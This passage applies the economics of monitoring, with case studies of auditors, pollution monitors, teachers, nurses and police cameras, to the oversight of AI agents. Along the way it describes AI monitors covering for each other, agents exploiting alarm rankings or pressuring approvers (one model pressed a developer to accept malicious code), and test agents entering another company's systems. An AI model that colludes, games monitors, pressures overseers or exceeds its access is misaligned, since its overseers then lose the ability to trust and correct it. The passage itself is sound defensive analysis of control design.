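A monitor may not bother to look even if nobody bribes him. *But Who will Monitor the Monitor?* (Rahman 2010, published in 2012) gives the example of Ann, a restaurant owner who hires Bob to count the till every night and tell her whether it matches the bills. If Ann pays a bonus for reporting a shortage, or for reporting a match, Bob will make that report without counting. If she pays him a fixed wage, he has no reason to lie, but he also has no reason to count.

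Rahman's solution is for Ann to take money from the till herself on some nights, without telling Bob. On those nights she pays him only if he reports a shortage, and on other nights only if he reports a match. Bob has to count the till to know which answer will earn his wage.

Suppose Bob wants $9 for the trouble of counting, and Ann takes money one night in ten. If she paid the same wage for either correct answer, Bob could report a match every night without counting and be right nine times in ten. Counting would earn him the wage on only one extra night in ten, so the wage would have to be $90 to make up for his trouble. Under Rahman's formula, Ann pays more for the answer that is seldom correct. In this example, she pays $10 for correctly reporting a match and $90 for correctly reporting a shortage. Bob then earns an average of $9 a night if he always gives the same answer, and $18 if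 he counts. The difference just covers his trouble, so slightly larger payments make counting his best choice. Ann's cost falls from $90 a night to about $18.

Bob also has a reason to report real theft, as long as he cannot tell it from Ann's tests. If a waiter steals on one in twenty of the nights when Ann takes nothing, Ann causes 69 percent of shortages. When Bob finds a shortage, reporting it earns him $62 on average, and hiding it earns him $3.

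In the general version, the principal usually asks a worker to work but occasionally tells the worker in secret to shirk, and pays the monitor if its report matches the instruction. The principal already knows the right answer, so it does not need a second monitor to check the first. The principal loses the work that the worker leaves undone during tests. Secretly telling the worker to do something harmless instead, such as wear socks of a different colour, would avoid that loss if the monitor had to look just as carefully to notice it.

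Rarer tests require larger rewards. If Ann took money only one night in a hundred, she would have to pay Bob about $900 for detecting it. The scheme also fails if the worker tells the monitor what the principal asked for, since both can then be idle and still collect their pay. Rahman replies that they may just as well keep quiet, but this is a weak defence because both gain by talking.

Rahman found many organisations that already work this way. American airport security superimposes images of bombs on its inspectors' X-ray screens, and government investigators have smuggled nuclear materials across the border to test the patrols. On Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, people who check image quality occasionally receive images whose quality is already known.

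Redwood Research used a similar test in *AI Control* (2023), in which one copy of OpenAI's GPT-4 wrote code and another checked it for deliberate flaws. Two copies of a model might cover for each other without any bribe, so the researchers included code they knew was flawed. A monitor that let flaws through to protect the other copy would then expose itself. This works only if the copies share no signal that distinguishes real flaws from planted ones, just as Ann's tests work only if Bob cannot recognise them.

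### Auditors chosen by the factories they audit

In Gujarat, an industrial state in western India, heavily polluting factories have had to hire private auditors since 1996. An auditor visits three times a year, measures emissions and reports to the state's pollution regulator. But the factory chooses the auditor and pays the fee. Some audits cost as little as $200, less than the cost of taking the measurements, which suggests that some auditors never took them.

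*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a two-year experiment in which the researchers and the regulator applied new audit rules to about half of 473 factories, chosen at random. The researchers randomly assigned an auditor to each of these factories, and a central fund paid the auditor a fixed $900, up from an average of about $480 under the old system. Engineers from independent colleges repeated a random fifth of the auditors' measurements on unannounced visits, usually within a couple of weeks. In the second year, the researchers also tied pay to accuracy, paying $1,050 an audit to the half of auditors whose readings best matched the engineers' and $700 to the worst quarter.

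The engineers also repeated measurements at some of the other factories to see what auditors did under the old rules. Auditors had reported that 7 percent of these factories exceeded the legal limit for airborne particles, but the engineers found that 59 percent did. Almost three quarters of the auditors' readings were just under the limit. Across all pollutants, the share of readings within the limits was 29 percentage points higher for auditors than for the engineers. Under the new rules, this gap was about 5 points.

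Some audit firms worked under both sets of rules at the same time and reported more pollution at the factories under the new rules, so the reform did more than attract more honest people.

Those factories also polluted less. About six months after the last audits, their emissions averaged 0.21 standard deviations below those of the other factories, mainly because they released less pollution into water. This estimate is less certain than the one for reporting, because a few extremely dirty factories in the comparison group contributed to it. It falls to 0.11 when Duflo and colleagues cap the most extreme 1 percent of readings. The share of readings within the legal limits hardly changed. The dirtiest factories made most of the cuts, probably because the regulator saves its harshest penalties, such as cutting off electricity, for them.

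The researchers introduced the changes together, so the experiment cannot show how much each one contributed. Reported pollution jumped when accuracy began to affect auditors' pay, which suggests the bonus helped. Duflo and colleagues argue that the changes depend on one another. Repeat measurements do little good if a factory can replace a strict auditor with a lenient one, and higher fees don't help much unless someone checks the auditor's work.

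### Readings that officials cannot edit

China's central government used automated monitors to deal with a similar conflict of interest. Local officials' promotions depended partly on meeting targets such as cleaner air, and they also collected the air-quality data. They could leave out the worst days or report lower pollution levels than they had measured. From about 2013, the central government connected monitoring stations to a network that sent it their readings in real time.

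*Can Technology Solve the Principal-Agent Problem?* (Greenstone, He and colleagues, 2019) compared readings from just before and just after the switch at 654 stations in 123 cities. Reported PM10 (particles no wider than a hundredth of a millimetre) jumped by 35 micrograms per cubic metre, about 35 percent of the average level after the switch. Satellite measurements did not jump, so the air had not suddenly become dirtier, and the stations measured PM10 with the same equipment as before.

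Cities could choose to switch before their deadline, and some might have picked a season when falling pollution would hide the change. But the jump was even larger, at 57 micrograms, in cities that switched on the deadline. Sulphur dioxide, which seldom determined a city's air-quality score, showed no clear jump. This fits the idea that officials had falsified the numbers that affected their careers.

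Dishonesty varied widely between cities. Of the 74 cities with good enough data for separate estimates, 33 had clearly under-reported pollution, and in 12 the estimated jump was above 75 micrograms. Poorer and more polluted cities tended to under-report more.

The network protects a reading once the instrument has taken it, but not the air around the instrument. Greenstone and colleagues mention press reports of people spraying water in front of monitors, though they suspect this was less common than false reporting. Software now alerts the central government when nearby stations disagree, which could expose spraying at one station. It would be less useful against a city that cleaned up the air around all its stations and nowhere else. An automatic record of an AI agent's work has a similar gap, because it can include every command the agent runs on one computer but nothing it does on another.

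Accurate monitors can also change what officials do. Axbard and Deng, in *Informed Enforcement*, found that China's monitors increased enforcement against local firms, improved its targeting and reduced pollution. These effects came from officials who faced performance incentives. The same incentives had given officials a reason to falsify readings, but once that became difficult, enforcing the rules was a better way to meet their targets.

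### Patrols and complaints

Auditors and automated monitors look for violations whether or not anyone has complained. The political scientists Mathew McCubbins and Thomas Schwartz called this "police patrol" oversight in *Congressional Oversight Overlooked* (1984). They contrasted it with "fire alarm" oversight, which gives citizens and interest groups the information and legal means to complain when an agency harms them. McCubbins and Schwartz thought the US Congress had good reason to prefer fire alarms, although critics had accused it of neglecting oversight because it patrolled so little. They argued that patrols spend time on conduct that harms nobody and still miss much of the conduct that does, whereas people who complain do much of the searching at their own expense.

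Suppose 20 of 1,000 jobs involve a violation. A principal that inspects 250 jobs at random will find 5 of the violations on average. If victims report 30% of violations, and 1% of proper jobs also lead to a complaint, the principal will receive about 16 complaints and find 6 violations by investigating them.

Complaints are much less useful when the harm is spread thinly across many people, as with the missing gravel in Olken's villages, or when the victims cannot recognise it. People breathing polluted air, for example, need something to compare with the official figures. In 2008 the US embassy in Beijing began publishing its own hourly readings, which were typically higher than the official ones, and public doubts about the official figures grew. A principal that wants complaints may therefore have to publish the evidence people need to make them.

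Outsiders can complain to an AI developer only about conduct that affects them. If an AI agent enters another company's computer systems, as OpenAI's test agents entered those of the AI platform Hugging Face in July 2026, that company has its own records to examine and a strong reason to complain. Nobody outside the developer is in that position when an agent weakens a safeguard on the developer's own network, so the developer has to patrol for such misconduct itself. It also has to patrol for anything it must stop before harm occurs, because victims usually complain afterwards.

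### Overseers of overseers

Large organisations have several levels of monitors. For example, voters rely on ministers to oversee the heads of agencies, who oversee their staff. *Oversight and Hierarchies* (Landa and Le Bihan, 2015) models a chain in which each overseer can put effort into investigating the person below, then decides whether to keep or dismiss them. The principal at the top sees only whether the policy succeeded and whom the overseers kept.

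In this model, overseers who learn the result before deciding whether to keep or dismiss an official never investigate. The principal judges the overseers with the same information, so they can protect their own jobs by keeping officials who succeed and dismissing those who fail. The principal therefore gains nothing from having them. Overseers who must decide before the result is known have a reason to investigate, because knowing how hard the official worked helps them predict the result. If the village hires an engineer to judge its contractor, it should ask for the verdict before the first rainy season shows how well the road holds up.

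Landa and Le Bihan also found that adding a single overseer creates little incentive to work hard. A second can help, because the first then has a stronger reason to reward good work and punish bad. Further overseers can help too, but only while the one at the top is unsure enough about the outcome to investigate.

Colleagues who do related work often make better monitors than managers, since they know what can go wrong. Ichihashi, Li and Zou (2026), in *Monitoring Hierarchies in Knowledge Production*, consider a lead engineer who cannot judge specialised work but can see whether people working on related problems reach consistent findings. Paying two engineers based on whether their findings agree is risky, because if each expects the other to be idle and report a guess, neither has a reason to work.

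The solution is a chain of checks. The lead engineer uses their own knowledge to check the person whose work is most closely related, then uses that person's reports to check the next, and so on. Nobody's pay depends on the report of someone further down the chain, so doubts about whether those people are working cannot spread upwards.

Checking an engineer's work against a monitor's gets more expensive as the two become less closely related. Suppose the engineer earns a bonus when a finding agrees with the monitor's, and a guess agrees half the time. If honest findings agree 90 percent of the time, working raises the chance of the bonus by 40 percentage points, so the bonus must be 2.5 times the cost of the work. If honest findings agree only 60 percent of the time, it must be 10 times that cost. A principal therefore has a reason to assign too much work close to what it already understands.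 A developer that uses AI systems to monitor other AI systems may have the same incentive, since the first monitor in the chain should be one whose verdicts people can check.

### When more watchers help less

Two monitors that each miss 20 percent of violations will together miss only 4 percent if their mistakes are unrelated. If they are copies of one AI model and miss the same violations, the second copy adds nothing. Two people can do worse than one if they rely on each other. If each catches only 40 percent of violations instead of 80 because they expect the other to catch the rest, and their mistakes are unrelated, together they will miss 36 percent, compared with 20 percent for one person working alone.

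Something similar may have happened in the Indonesian villages. Olken had assigned audits and invitations to village meetings independently, so some villages had both. In *Can Top-down Monitoring Crowd-Out Grassroots Participation?* (2020), Gonzalez, Harvey and Tzachrista reanalysed the data to see whether audits changed what the invitations achieved. They concentrated on invitations that schools had handed out, because village officials could not steer those to their friends. Some of the invitations came with comment forms. The average share of road spending that went missing was:

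| | Audit unlikely | Audit certain |
|---|---|---|
| No invitations | 30.3% | 19.2% |
| Invitations through schools | 21.2% | 20.1% |

In villages that were not certain to be audited, the invitations reduced missing spending almost as much as an audit did, and Gonzalez and colleagues calculate that they were nearly three times as cost-effective. In villages that were certain to be audited, the invitations had no measurable effect. Olken's overall estimate of the villagers' influence was small partly because it averaged the two groups.

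In villages that were not certain to be audited, invitations also led people to raise more problems at the meetings and made the meetings more likely to take serious action, such as replacing a supplier. Neither effect appeared in villages that were certain to be audited. Invitations increased attendance in both groups, and the difference between the two increases could be due to chance.

Gonzalez and colleagues suggest that villagers saw less point in speaking up when auditors were coming anyway. Suppose a villager values an honestly built road at 10, and the time and awkwardness of speaking up at minus 2. If a complaint raises the chance of an honest road by 30 percentage points, its expected benefit is 3, so the villager complains. If an audit has already removed much of the theft and a complaint adds only 10 points, the expected benefit is 1, so the villager stays quiet.

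The data fit this explanation but do not prove it. The researchers chose their comparison long after the experiment, and splitting the villages into smaller groups makes each estimate less certain. They also cannot tell whether auditors would work less carefully if villagers were watching, because every audit followed the same procedure. For a government with little money, the result suggests sending auditors to villages where residents are unlikely to speak up, and sending invitations through schools in the rest.

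AI agents can also leave the checking to one another. On software and consulting tasks, teams of agents sometimes act less safely than a single agent, and *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan and colleagues, November 2026) attributes much of the difference to diffusion of responsibility. Agents in teams checked less and were more likely to ignore or deflect the problems they found. Letting the agents talk in a group chat or criticise one another's work did not reliably help. Naming one agent as safety lead did, and so did having the coordinating agent publish a safety specification. A safety lead has less reason to assume that another agent will do the checking.

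The same remedy might have helped in the villages, where residents were invited to meetings to monitor the road but no one was individually responsible for doing so. A village could instead ask one resident to count the gravel trucks and another to check the wages, and keep those jobs separate from the auditors'.

### Outside evaluators at Anthropic and OpenAI

In October 2026 Anthropic gave six staff members of the evaluator METR access similar to that of its own employees. Its announcement, *An update on independent evaluators*, compared them to the examiners that regulators station inside large banks. In November OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with METR and three other organisations that study AI models: Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire.

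Both companies chose their own evaluators, as factories did in Gujarat before the reform. The comparison with banks is weakest here, because a bank cannot choose its examiner or replace one who is too strict. A developer can decline to renew its arrangement with an evaluator, so an evaluator that values its access has a reason not to upset the developer. Reputation, however, gives the evaluator a reason to report accurately. Gujarat's auditors sold their reports to factories that wanted lenient ones, whereas an evaluator that publishes its findings would lose much of its value to everyone, including the developer, if readers stopped believing them.

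How a monitor is paid matters less than who has the power to choose it. American banks pay fees towards their own supervision, and Gujarat's auditors became more honest when a central fund paid them more. METR has in the past relied on donations and not charged developers for evaluations, although it has accepted free access to models and computing credits. Refusing fees removes one source of pressure, but an evaluator of unreleased models still depends on the developer for access.

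METR has strong access at Anthropic because its staff can look around like employees and may come across problems that nobody thought to ask about. Anthropic's other evaluators see less and have more limited rights to publish. Each of OpenAI's four assessors works within an agreed scope, so they could all miss a serious problem that falls outside all four scopes. Having four assessors helps to check their accuracy only where two of them examine the same thing.

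Anthropic and OpenAI have only partial control over what their evaluators publish. Anthropic cannot veto METR's reports but can require narrow redactions. OpenAI's assessors publish independently, though OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays. Some redaction is reasonable, because a report might otherwise reveal trade secrets or explain how to defeat a safeguard. But the developer also has the most to gain from removing an embarrassing finding. An evaluator could reduce this risk by marking every redaction and stating whether the missing material would change its conclusions. A delay can do more harm than a redaction if the model is already in use before the report comes out.

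Following Gujarat's reform, an outside body could assign evaluators to developers and pay the evaluators from a common fund, and a second evaluator could repeat a random fifth of the first one's work without warning. Whether to rotate evaluators is harder to judge. Gujarat already barred an audit firm from auditing the same factory for more than three years in a row, and Tirole's argument about long relationships supports such limits. But an evaluator may need many months to learn how a developer's systems work, and replacing it would lose that knowledge. Replacing a third of the embedded staff each year would keep most of the knowledge and let newcomers question what their colleagues had come to accept.

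## Acting on what monitoring shows

A developer that receives a critical report from an outside evaluator still has to decide how to respond. Such reports are rare enough for senior staff to read every one. An automated monitor that checks each of an AI agent's actions produces far more warnings, and the principal may not have enough people to investigate them.

### More alarms than anyone can read

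Suppose a company's AI agents take 10,000 actions a day, of which 100 are bad. A monitor flags 90 percent of the bad actions and 5 percent of the proper ones. It raises 90 real alarms and 495 false ones, so only about 15 percent of its 585 alarms are real. If staff have time to review 200 alarms a day and pick them at random, they will find about 31 of the 100 bad actions. They will miss about 59 that the monitor flagged and 10 that it didn't.

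As long as there are more alarms than reviews, the number of bad actions that staff find is

found = real alarms × (reviews / all alarms)

Better detection hardly helps this company. A monitor that flagged every bad action would raise the number found only from 31 to 34. Halving the false alarms would raise it to 53, and doubling the staff would raise it to 62.

The company could also rank the alarms. Suppose the monitor rates 80 percent of real alarms and 20 percent of false ones as strong, and the rest as weak. Staff can then read all 171 strong alarms and 29 of the 414 weak ones, and will find about 73 bad actions.

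Ranking takes no extra staff time, but it works best when most bad actions are mistakes, because an agent could deliberately exploit it. If an agent learned which bad actions get a weak rating, staff would have only a 6 percent chance of finding any one of them, which is too low to deter the agent in the inspection game. Choosing alarms at random would give staff a 31 percent chance, which is high enough. Staff could restore the deterrent while still ranking alarms by reading 116 weak ones a day, but they would then have time for only 84 strong ones and would find about 40 bad actions.

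A monitor that is stricter about what it flags would raise fewer false alarms but usually miss more bad actions. Suppose a stricter setting flags 70 percent of bad actions and 1 percent of proper ones. Staff can read all 169 alarms and will find 70 bad actions, more than twice as many as before. The other 30 raise no alarm. The original setting is better only if staff can read more than 455 alarms a day.

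Automatic blocking doesn't depend on staff time. If the company blocks every flagged action, it stops 90 bad actions and 495 proper ones. That is worthwhile only if letting a bad action through does more than 5.5 times as much harm as blocking a proper one, which may be true of payments to unknown accounts but not of renaming files. If the company blocks only actions with strong alarms, it stops 72 bad actions and 99 proper ones, so letting a bad action through needs to be only about 1.4 times as harmful as blocking a proper one. Staff can then spend their time on the weak alarms and find about 9 more bad actions.

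| Arrangement | Bad actions found or stopped | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Review 200 alarms at random | 31 | Nobody reads 385 alarms |
| Review strong alarms first | 73 | An agent can exploit the ranking |
| Use a stricter setting | 70 | 30 bad actions raise no alarm |
| Block every flagged action | 90 | 495 proper actions blocked |
| Block strong alarms, review 200 weak ones | 81 | 99 proper actions blocked |
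| Hire enough staff to read every alarm | 90 | Almost three times the staff |

If every flagged action were held until someone had reviewed it, the queue would grow by 385 actions a day. After five days, 1,925 actions would be waiting, about 1,630 of them proper, and staff would be under pressure to approve them in bulk.

### Teachers with cameras

Once staff have found a bad action, someone has to act on it. In 2003 Seva Mandir, a charity that ran about 150 one-teacher schools in villages around Udaipur in northern India, already knew that many of its teachers were often absent. It scolded the worst offenders and threatened to dismiss them. When researchers visited that August, 44 percent of teachers were absent and their schools were closed.

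*Incentives Work* (Duflo, Hanna and Ryan, 2011) reports an experiment in which Seva Mandir gave cameras to 57 randomly chosen schools and left 56 others as they were. A pupil photographed the teacher and the class at the start and end of each day. The camera stamped each picture with the date and time, and had seals that would reveal tampering. A day counted only if the two pictures were at least five hours apart and both showed at least eight children.

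Teachers with cameras earned 500 rupees a month for up to 10 days' work and 50 rupees for each further day. A teacher who came on 20 days earned 1,000 rupees, the same as the flat salary in the other schools, and one who came on 12 days earned 600.

Over 30 months of unannounced visits, researchers found 21 percent of teachers absent in the schools with cameras and 42 percent in the others. When the school was open, teachers with cameras were as likely to be teaching as those without. After a year, their pupils' test scores were 0.17 standard deviations higher than those of pupils in the other schools. Teachers cheated, by appearing in both photographs but being away in between, in only 4 percent of the cases that researchers could check.

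The cameras might have worked because teachers disliked being watched, but the pay rule let the researchers look for the effect of money. A teacher who had come on only 5 of the first 20 working days could not earn a bonus that month, although the camera still recorded every day. Such teachers were more likely to come to work once a new month began and they could earn the bonus again. Attendance did not jump in this way among teachers who were already earning it. Duflo and colleagues estimate that the money can explain the whole difference in attendance between the two groups of schools. Seva Mandir did not dismiss any teacher during the experiment.

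The improvement lasted, though it shrank. Four years after the scheme began, attendance was 72 percent in the schools with cameras and 61 percent in the others.

### Nurses with time clocks

Seva Mandir later tried something similar with government nurses in the same district, where a survey had found that local health centres were closed 56 percent of the time. *Putting a Band-Aid on a Corpse* (Banerjee, Duflo and Glennerster, 2008) describes two randomised experiments. Seva Mandir monitored the nurse every Monday at 33 centres with one nurse, with 39 similar centres for comparison. It also monitored the more recently hired nurse three days a week at 16 centres with two nurses, with 12 centres for comparison.

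Three times a day, the nurse had to sign a register fixed to the wall and stamp it with a tamper-proof time clock. Seva Mandir collected the registers and sent a monthly summary to the health administration. The administration had announced that a nurse absent on more than half of the monitored days in a month would lose pay for every recorded absence, and would be suspended if this happened for a second month.

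The scheme worked well for about six months. Between May and October 2006, unannounced visits to one-nurse centres on Mondays found 59 percent of monitored nurses present, compared with 30 percent of unmonitored nurses. From November to the following June, 43 percent of each group were present. By July 2007, attendance had fallen to about 25 percent among monitored nurses, lower than among unmonitored nurses.

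The official records did not show this rise in absence because they listed more and more days as "exempt" or as days when the clock was broken. Some clocks looked as if someone had thrown them against a wall. A nurse with a broken clock did not have to stamp the register until she had met a monitor to have it repaired or replaced, so she could avoid monitoring by not meeting one. Exempt days were meant for official duties such as meetings and vaccination work, and needed approval from the nurse's supervisors at a larger health centre.

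Excuses were especially valuable because the penalty applied only above a threshold absence rate. Suppose a nurse comes to work on 4 of 12 monitored days. She has missed 67 percent of them and loses 8 days' pay. If her supervisor excuses 3 of the absences, they count as attendance, her absence rate falls to 42 percent, which is below the threshold, and she loses nothing. Under the teachers' scheme, excusing 3 days would have been worth at most 150 rupees.

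The supervisors also controlled the nurses' pay. They refused to show the researchers their lists of exempt days, but other records showed no increase in official meetings. Reported field work, which nobody could verify, had increased instead. Banerjee and colleagues explain that the scheme was the district head's idea, so health officials probably could not refuse it. But those officials had to face the nurses' complaints, and accepting excuses let them follow the rules on paper while the penalties disappeared. Patients put little pressure on them to do otherwise, since few people used the centres and attendance was no higher when the nurses were there.

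J-PAL's *Incentives for Nurses in the Public Health Care System in Udaipur, India* concludes that incentives quickly fail if supervisors have any discretion over applying them. Comparing the nurses with the teachers cannot prove this, because the teachers had short contracts and many qualified people wanted their jobs, while many of the nurses had permanent posts. The change in the nurses' attendance over time is better evidence. They came to work when officials were deducting pay and stopped coming when officials excused them, although the clocks and the written penalties remained the same.

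### When discretion helps

Supervisors can also use discretion to make monitoring more effective. In Gujarat, where auditors had been passing factories that broke pollution limits, extra inspections by the state regulator did little to reduce pollution. *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2018) found that the regulator already concentrated its inspections on the factories it expected to be the dirtiest. Half of all factories received fewer than one inspection a year, while the suspected worst could receive ten.

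In simulations by Duflo and colleagues, inspections of factories the regulator chose reduced pollution three times as much as the same number assigned at random. Adding inspections across the board therefore achieves little, because many go to factories with less pollution to cut. The regulator's choices were still far from ideal. The researchers found that it knew little about each factory's pollution and that better monitoring would reduce emissions.

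The regulator in Gujarat used its discretion over where to look to pursue heavy polluters, while the health officials in Udaipur used their discretion over whether an absence counted to protect the nurses. A principal can safely let people choose where to look if they know more than it does and share its goals. Before letting them decide whether a finding counts, it should ask who will complain if they apply the penalty and who will complain if they don't.

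*Data and Policy Decisions* (Callen, Gulzar and colleagues, 2020) examines whether senior officials act on information once they have it. The researchers worked with the health department of Punjab, a Pakistani province of 100 million people where doctors were present at only 24 percent of rural clinics during opening hours. Inspectors in 18 randomly chosen districts received a smartphone app that sent their reports to an online dashboard for senior officials, while inspectors in 17 others kept using paper forms. The app recorded the time and place of each visit, and inspectors had to photograph all the staff they reported as present.

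After about six months, inspectors had visited 52 percent of clinics in the districts with the app during the previous month, compared with 26 percent elsewhere. After a year, the figures were 34 and 24 percent, a difference that could be due to chance. The researchers found no clear evidence that the extra inspections improved staff attendance.

The researchers also built a second test into the dashboard. It flagged a clinic in red if an inspector had found three or more of its staff absent, usually out of seven. Only the research team knew this rule. Clinics with two absences should be much like clinics with three, so a difference in later attendance would suggest that officials had responded to the flag. On surprise visits 11 to 25 days after the inspections, doctors were present at 23.6 percent of unflagged clinics and an estimated 41.3 percent of flagged ones.

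This result is promising but uncertain. It comes from 130 reports, and the data are compatible with a gain of 2 to 34 percentage points. The effect was no longer statistically significant when the researchers included clinics further from the cutoff. But they found no similar jump in attendance between clinics with one and two absences, or between those with three and four, where the highlighting did not change.

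The red flag showed officials where to look first, as ranking does for a long list of alarms. It added no new facts, since they could already see the absences on the dashboard. The department's staff thought senior officials had probably responded with verbal reprimands, so fairly weak authority may be enough if someone uses it. Callen and colleagues also found larger effects where the senior official scored better on tests of personality and motivation for public service, and smaller effects where local politicians faced little competition. Both patterns fit the idea that officials need a reason to act, though Callen and colleagues treat them as speculative.

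### Police body cameras

American police forces adopted body cameras partly because they hoped officers would behave better if they knew they were being recorded. Yokum, Ravishankar and Coppock, in *A randomized control trial evaluating the effects of police body-worn cameras*, tested this with 2,224 officers in Washington, DC. They randomly assigned cameras to 1,189 of them and followed both groups for at least seven months.

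The cameras had no detectable effect. The best estimate for recorded uses of force was an increase of 74 per 1,000 officers a year, with an uncertainty range from a fall of 97 to a rise of 245. For complaints, it was an increase of 57, with a range from a fall of 23 to a rise of 137. Arrests for disorderly conduct and court outcomes did not clearly change either.

Yokum and colleagues consider several explanations. The simplest is that officers and members of the public get used to the camera, or don't notice it in a tense moment. Washington may also be unusual, but the cameras had no significant effect in any of its seven police districts, which differ greatly from one another.

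Officers without cameras may have behaved better because they often worked beside officers who had them. About a third of calls involved both groups. If this had hidden a real effect, force and complaints should have fallen in both groups after the cameras arrived, but they did not. Bystanders' phones and street cameras might already have influenced officers in the same way, so the researchers looked at force used at night, when those cameras record less, and again found no effect. Officers with cameras did use them, uploading about 665 videos a year each, compared with 14 for officers without them.

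The study relied on officers' own reports of force. If cameras led officers to report incidents they would previously have left out, the reports could have missed a real fall in force. The researchers thought it implausible that cameras would greatly reduce unreported force while leaving reported force almost unchanged.

Officers may also have doubted that anyone would watch the footage. At 11 minutes per recording, each officer with a camera produced about 122 hours of video a year, and the whole group about 145,000 hours. Watching all of it would take about 80 people working full time. A teacher in Udaipur knew that each photograph would affect the next payment, whereas most police footage has no automatic consequence for the officer.

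Reviews that combine many studies are somewhat more favourable to cameras. *Body-worn cameras' effects on police officers and citizen behavior* (2020), which covers 30 studies, found 16.6 percent fewer complaints against officers who wore them. The review could not establish whether officers or members of the public had behaved better, or whether people had become less willing to complain. The effects on use of force varied widely between studies. According to the Council on Criminal Justice's *Policy Assessment*, a later analysis found an average reduction in force of 9.6 percent, mainly because it included one study with a large effect.

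A broader review found similar averages but could not rule out chance. Jefferys, Crubaugh and colleagues (2025), in *Systematic Review and Meta-Analysis Findings*, combined 18 studies of police reforms, 10 of them about cameras. After the reforms, force was 11 percent lower (range 25 percent lower to 5 percent higher) and complaints were 18 percent lower (range 39 percent lower to 12 percent higher). These averages are only indirect evidence about cameras because they also include training and other reforms.

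Who controls the camera may explain some of the variation. A summary by the Crime and Justice Research Alliance reports that restricting officers' freedom to turn cameras on and off may reduce their use of force. An officer who can switch off the camera before a confrontation can escape monitoring, much like a nurse whose time clock is broken. Washington had rules on when to record, and its officers seem to have followed them, so the department may have needed to change what happened after the recording.

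### People who approve an AI agent's actions

Many companies ask a person to approve an AI agent's actions before it takes them. In principle, this meets two of the conditions for control, since the person sees the action in time and can refuse it, but approval can become a formality. The experiments above involved people supervising other people, so they cannot show how often this happens with AI agents, but some arithmetic shows why it might.

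One person approving all 10,000 of the company's daily actions in an eight-hour day would have less than three seconds for each. They could approve everything without reading it and be right 99 percent of the time, much as Bob could report a match every night without counting the till. So a high approval rate, or a low rate of known mistakes, does not show that the approver is paying attention.

Asking for fewer approvals gives the approver more time to consider each one. Suppose 300 of the 10,000 actions are hard to undo, such as payments and deletions, and these include 40 of the 100 bad ones. An approver who handles only these 300 has 96 seconds for each, and about one in eight should be refused. If the approver recognises 80 percent of the bad ones, 32 are prevented. The company can leave the other 9,700 actions to its monitor and correct mistakes afterwards.

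People may also rely too much on a monitor's verdict. An approver who accepts whatever the monitor has passed adds no protection beyond the monitor's own. The company could reduce this risk by having approvers record a decision before they see the verdict, though each decision would take longer.

A queue full of false alarms can encourage reviewers to dismiss alarms without reading them. With 585 alarms, a reviewer who dismisses every one unread is right 85 percent of the time. Among the strong alarms, 42 percent are real, so a reviewer who does this is wrong far more often and is more likely to learn of some of the mistakes. Ranking the alarms may therefore help reviewers stay attentive as well as save them time. If reviewers missed 30 percent of the bad actions they read, the number found by random review would drop from 31 to about 22.

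The information an approver sees matters as much as the time they have to review it. An agent's summary of its own request has the same problems as any other report from the agent, so the approver should be able to see the exact command, the files or accounts it affects and whose credentials it uses. An agent may also pressure the approver, as Claude Mythos 5 did when it pressed a software developer to accept malicious code. It is safer if the agent can contact the approver only through the request itself.

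The evidence available to human reviewers may also get worse. For *Loss of Oversight*, Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues interviewed 25 experts and reviewed the literature on the signals people use to oversee AI systems, including the systems' behaviour, written reasoning and internal activity. They conclude that the properties current oversight depends on are likely to erode unless developers intervene. They recommend that developers track and report changes in these properties, design systems to preserve them, and invest in newer methods as a fallback.

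Reviewers could easily miss such a decline unless they deliberately track it. Suppose the share of bad actions that the company's monitor catches drops from 90 percent to 60 percent, with no change in false alarms. Alarms fall only from 585 to 555. When staff review 200 randomly chosen alarms, they find about 22 bad actions instead of 31, which managers could mistake for an improvement in the agents' conduct.

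The company could tell the difference by planting some requests it knows to be bad, provided the system cannot carry them out. If a monitor used to flag 36 of 40 planted requests and now flags 24, it has got worse. The company can test human approvers the same way. If an approver refuses 24 of 40 planted requests, the best estimate is that they miss 40 percent of bad requests, though with so few tests the true figure could plausibly be from about 25 to 55 percent. As with Ann's tests of Bob, the approver must not be able to recognise the planted requests.

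Even an attentive approver needs a reason to refuse. A project manager waiting for the agent to finish is set back by every delay, while the harm from a bad action may fall on another department or on customers. The manager is in much the same position as the Udaipur health officials, who heard from the nurses but seldom from patients. The company could assign approval of risky actions to someone whose deadlines don't depend on the agent, and judge that person partly by how they handle planted requests. It should also count the proper actions they refuse, because an approver who is blamed only for accidents can avoid blame by refusing everything.

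### A checklist for using a signal

The factory whose purchasing agent placed forty overpriced orders had a complete log and still lost about 333,000 rupees. Before paying for more monitoring, it should answer four questions:

- Who receives the signal? It should go to a named buyer who knows the market price, with a named substitute for holidays. The buyer also needs enough time to read every alarm, or a ranking that says which ones to read first.
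- How soon do they receive it? If the agent spreads its forty orders evenly over 20 working days, a monthly review comes after all the losses. A weekly review limits them to about 83,000 rupees and a daily one to about 17,000. A check before each order goes out could prevent them entirely.
- What authority do they have? The buyer should be able to hold an order and suspend the agent's spending without asking the manager who wants the parts. If other people can overrule the buyer or excuse an order, the factory should record who did so and why, and have someone outside the department review those exceptions.
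- What reason do they have to use it? If holding an order only earns the buyer complaints about late deliveries, the buyer will soon stop holding orders. The factory could charge overpayments to the buyer's budget, or make some responses automatic, as Seva Mandir did with the teachers' pay.

The factory can check the answers by planting an overpriced order, which the supplier has agreed not to fill, and timing how long someone takes to cancel it.

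## When watching less works better

The buyer who checks the factory's orders can hold any of them. If the purchasing agent were an employee, this power would have a drawback even if the buyer always used it well, because an employee who expects the buyer to choose the supplier anyway has little reason to spend a week finding a better one.

### The right to decide and real influence

*Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) distinguishes formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over the decision. A company's directors have formal authority over a manager's investment plans. But directors who know little about the plans cannot tell which alternative is better. If they think the manager's interests are close enough to the company's, they do best to approve whatever the manager proposes, so the manager has real authority. The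 directors can take it back by learning enough to choose for themselves, but the manager will then put less work into finding good plans.

Suppose the principal's favourite project is worth 1 to it, but it can identify that project only when it is informed. The agent's favourite is worth 0.9 to the principal and 0.8 to the agent, who gains nothing from the principal's favourite. Finding a project with probability e costs the agent e²/2 in effort. An informed principal ignores the agent's proposal, so if the principal is informed with probability E, the agent's expected gain is

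(1 − E) × e × 0.8 − e² / 2

This is highest at e = 0.8 × (1 − E), so the agent makes less effort the more often the principal is informed. Before paying for its information, the principal can expect

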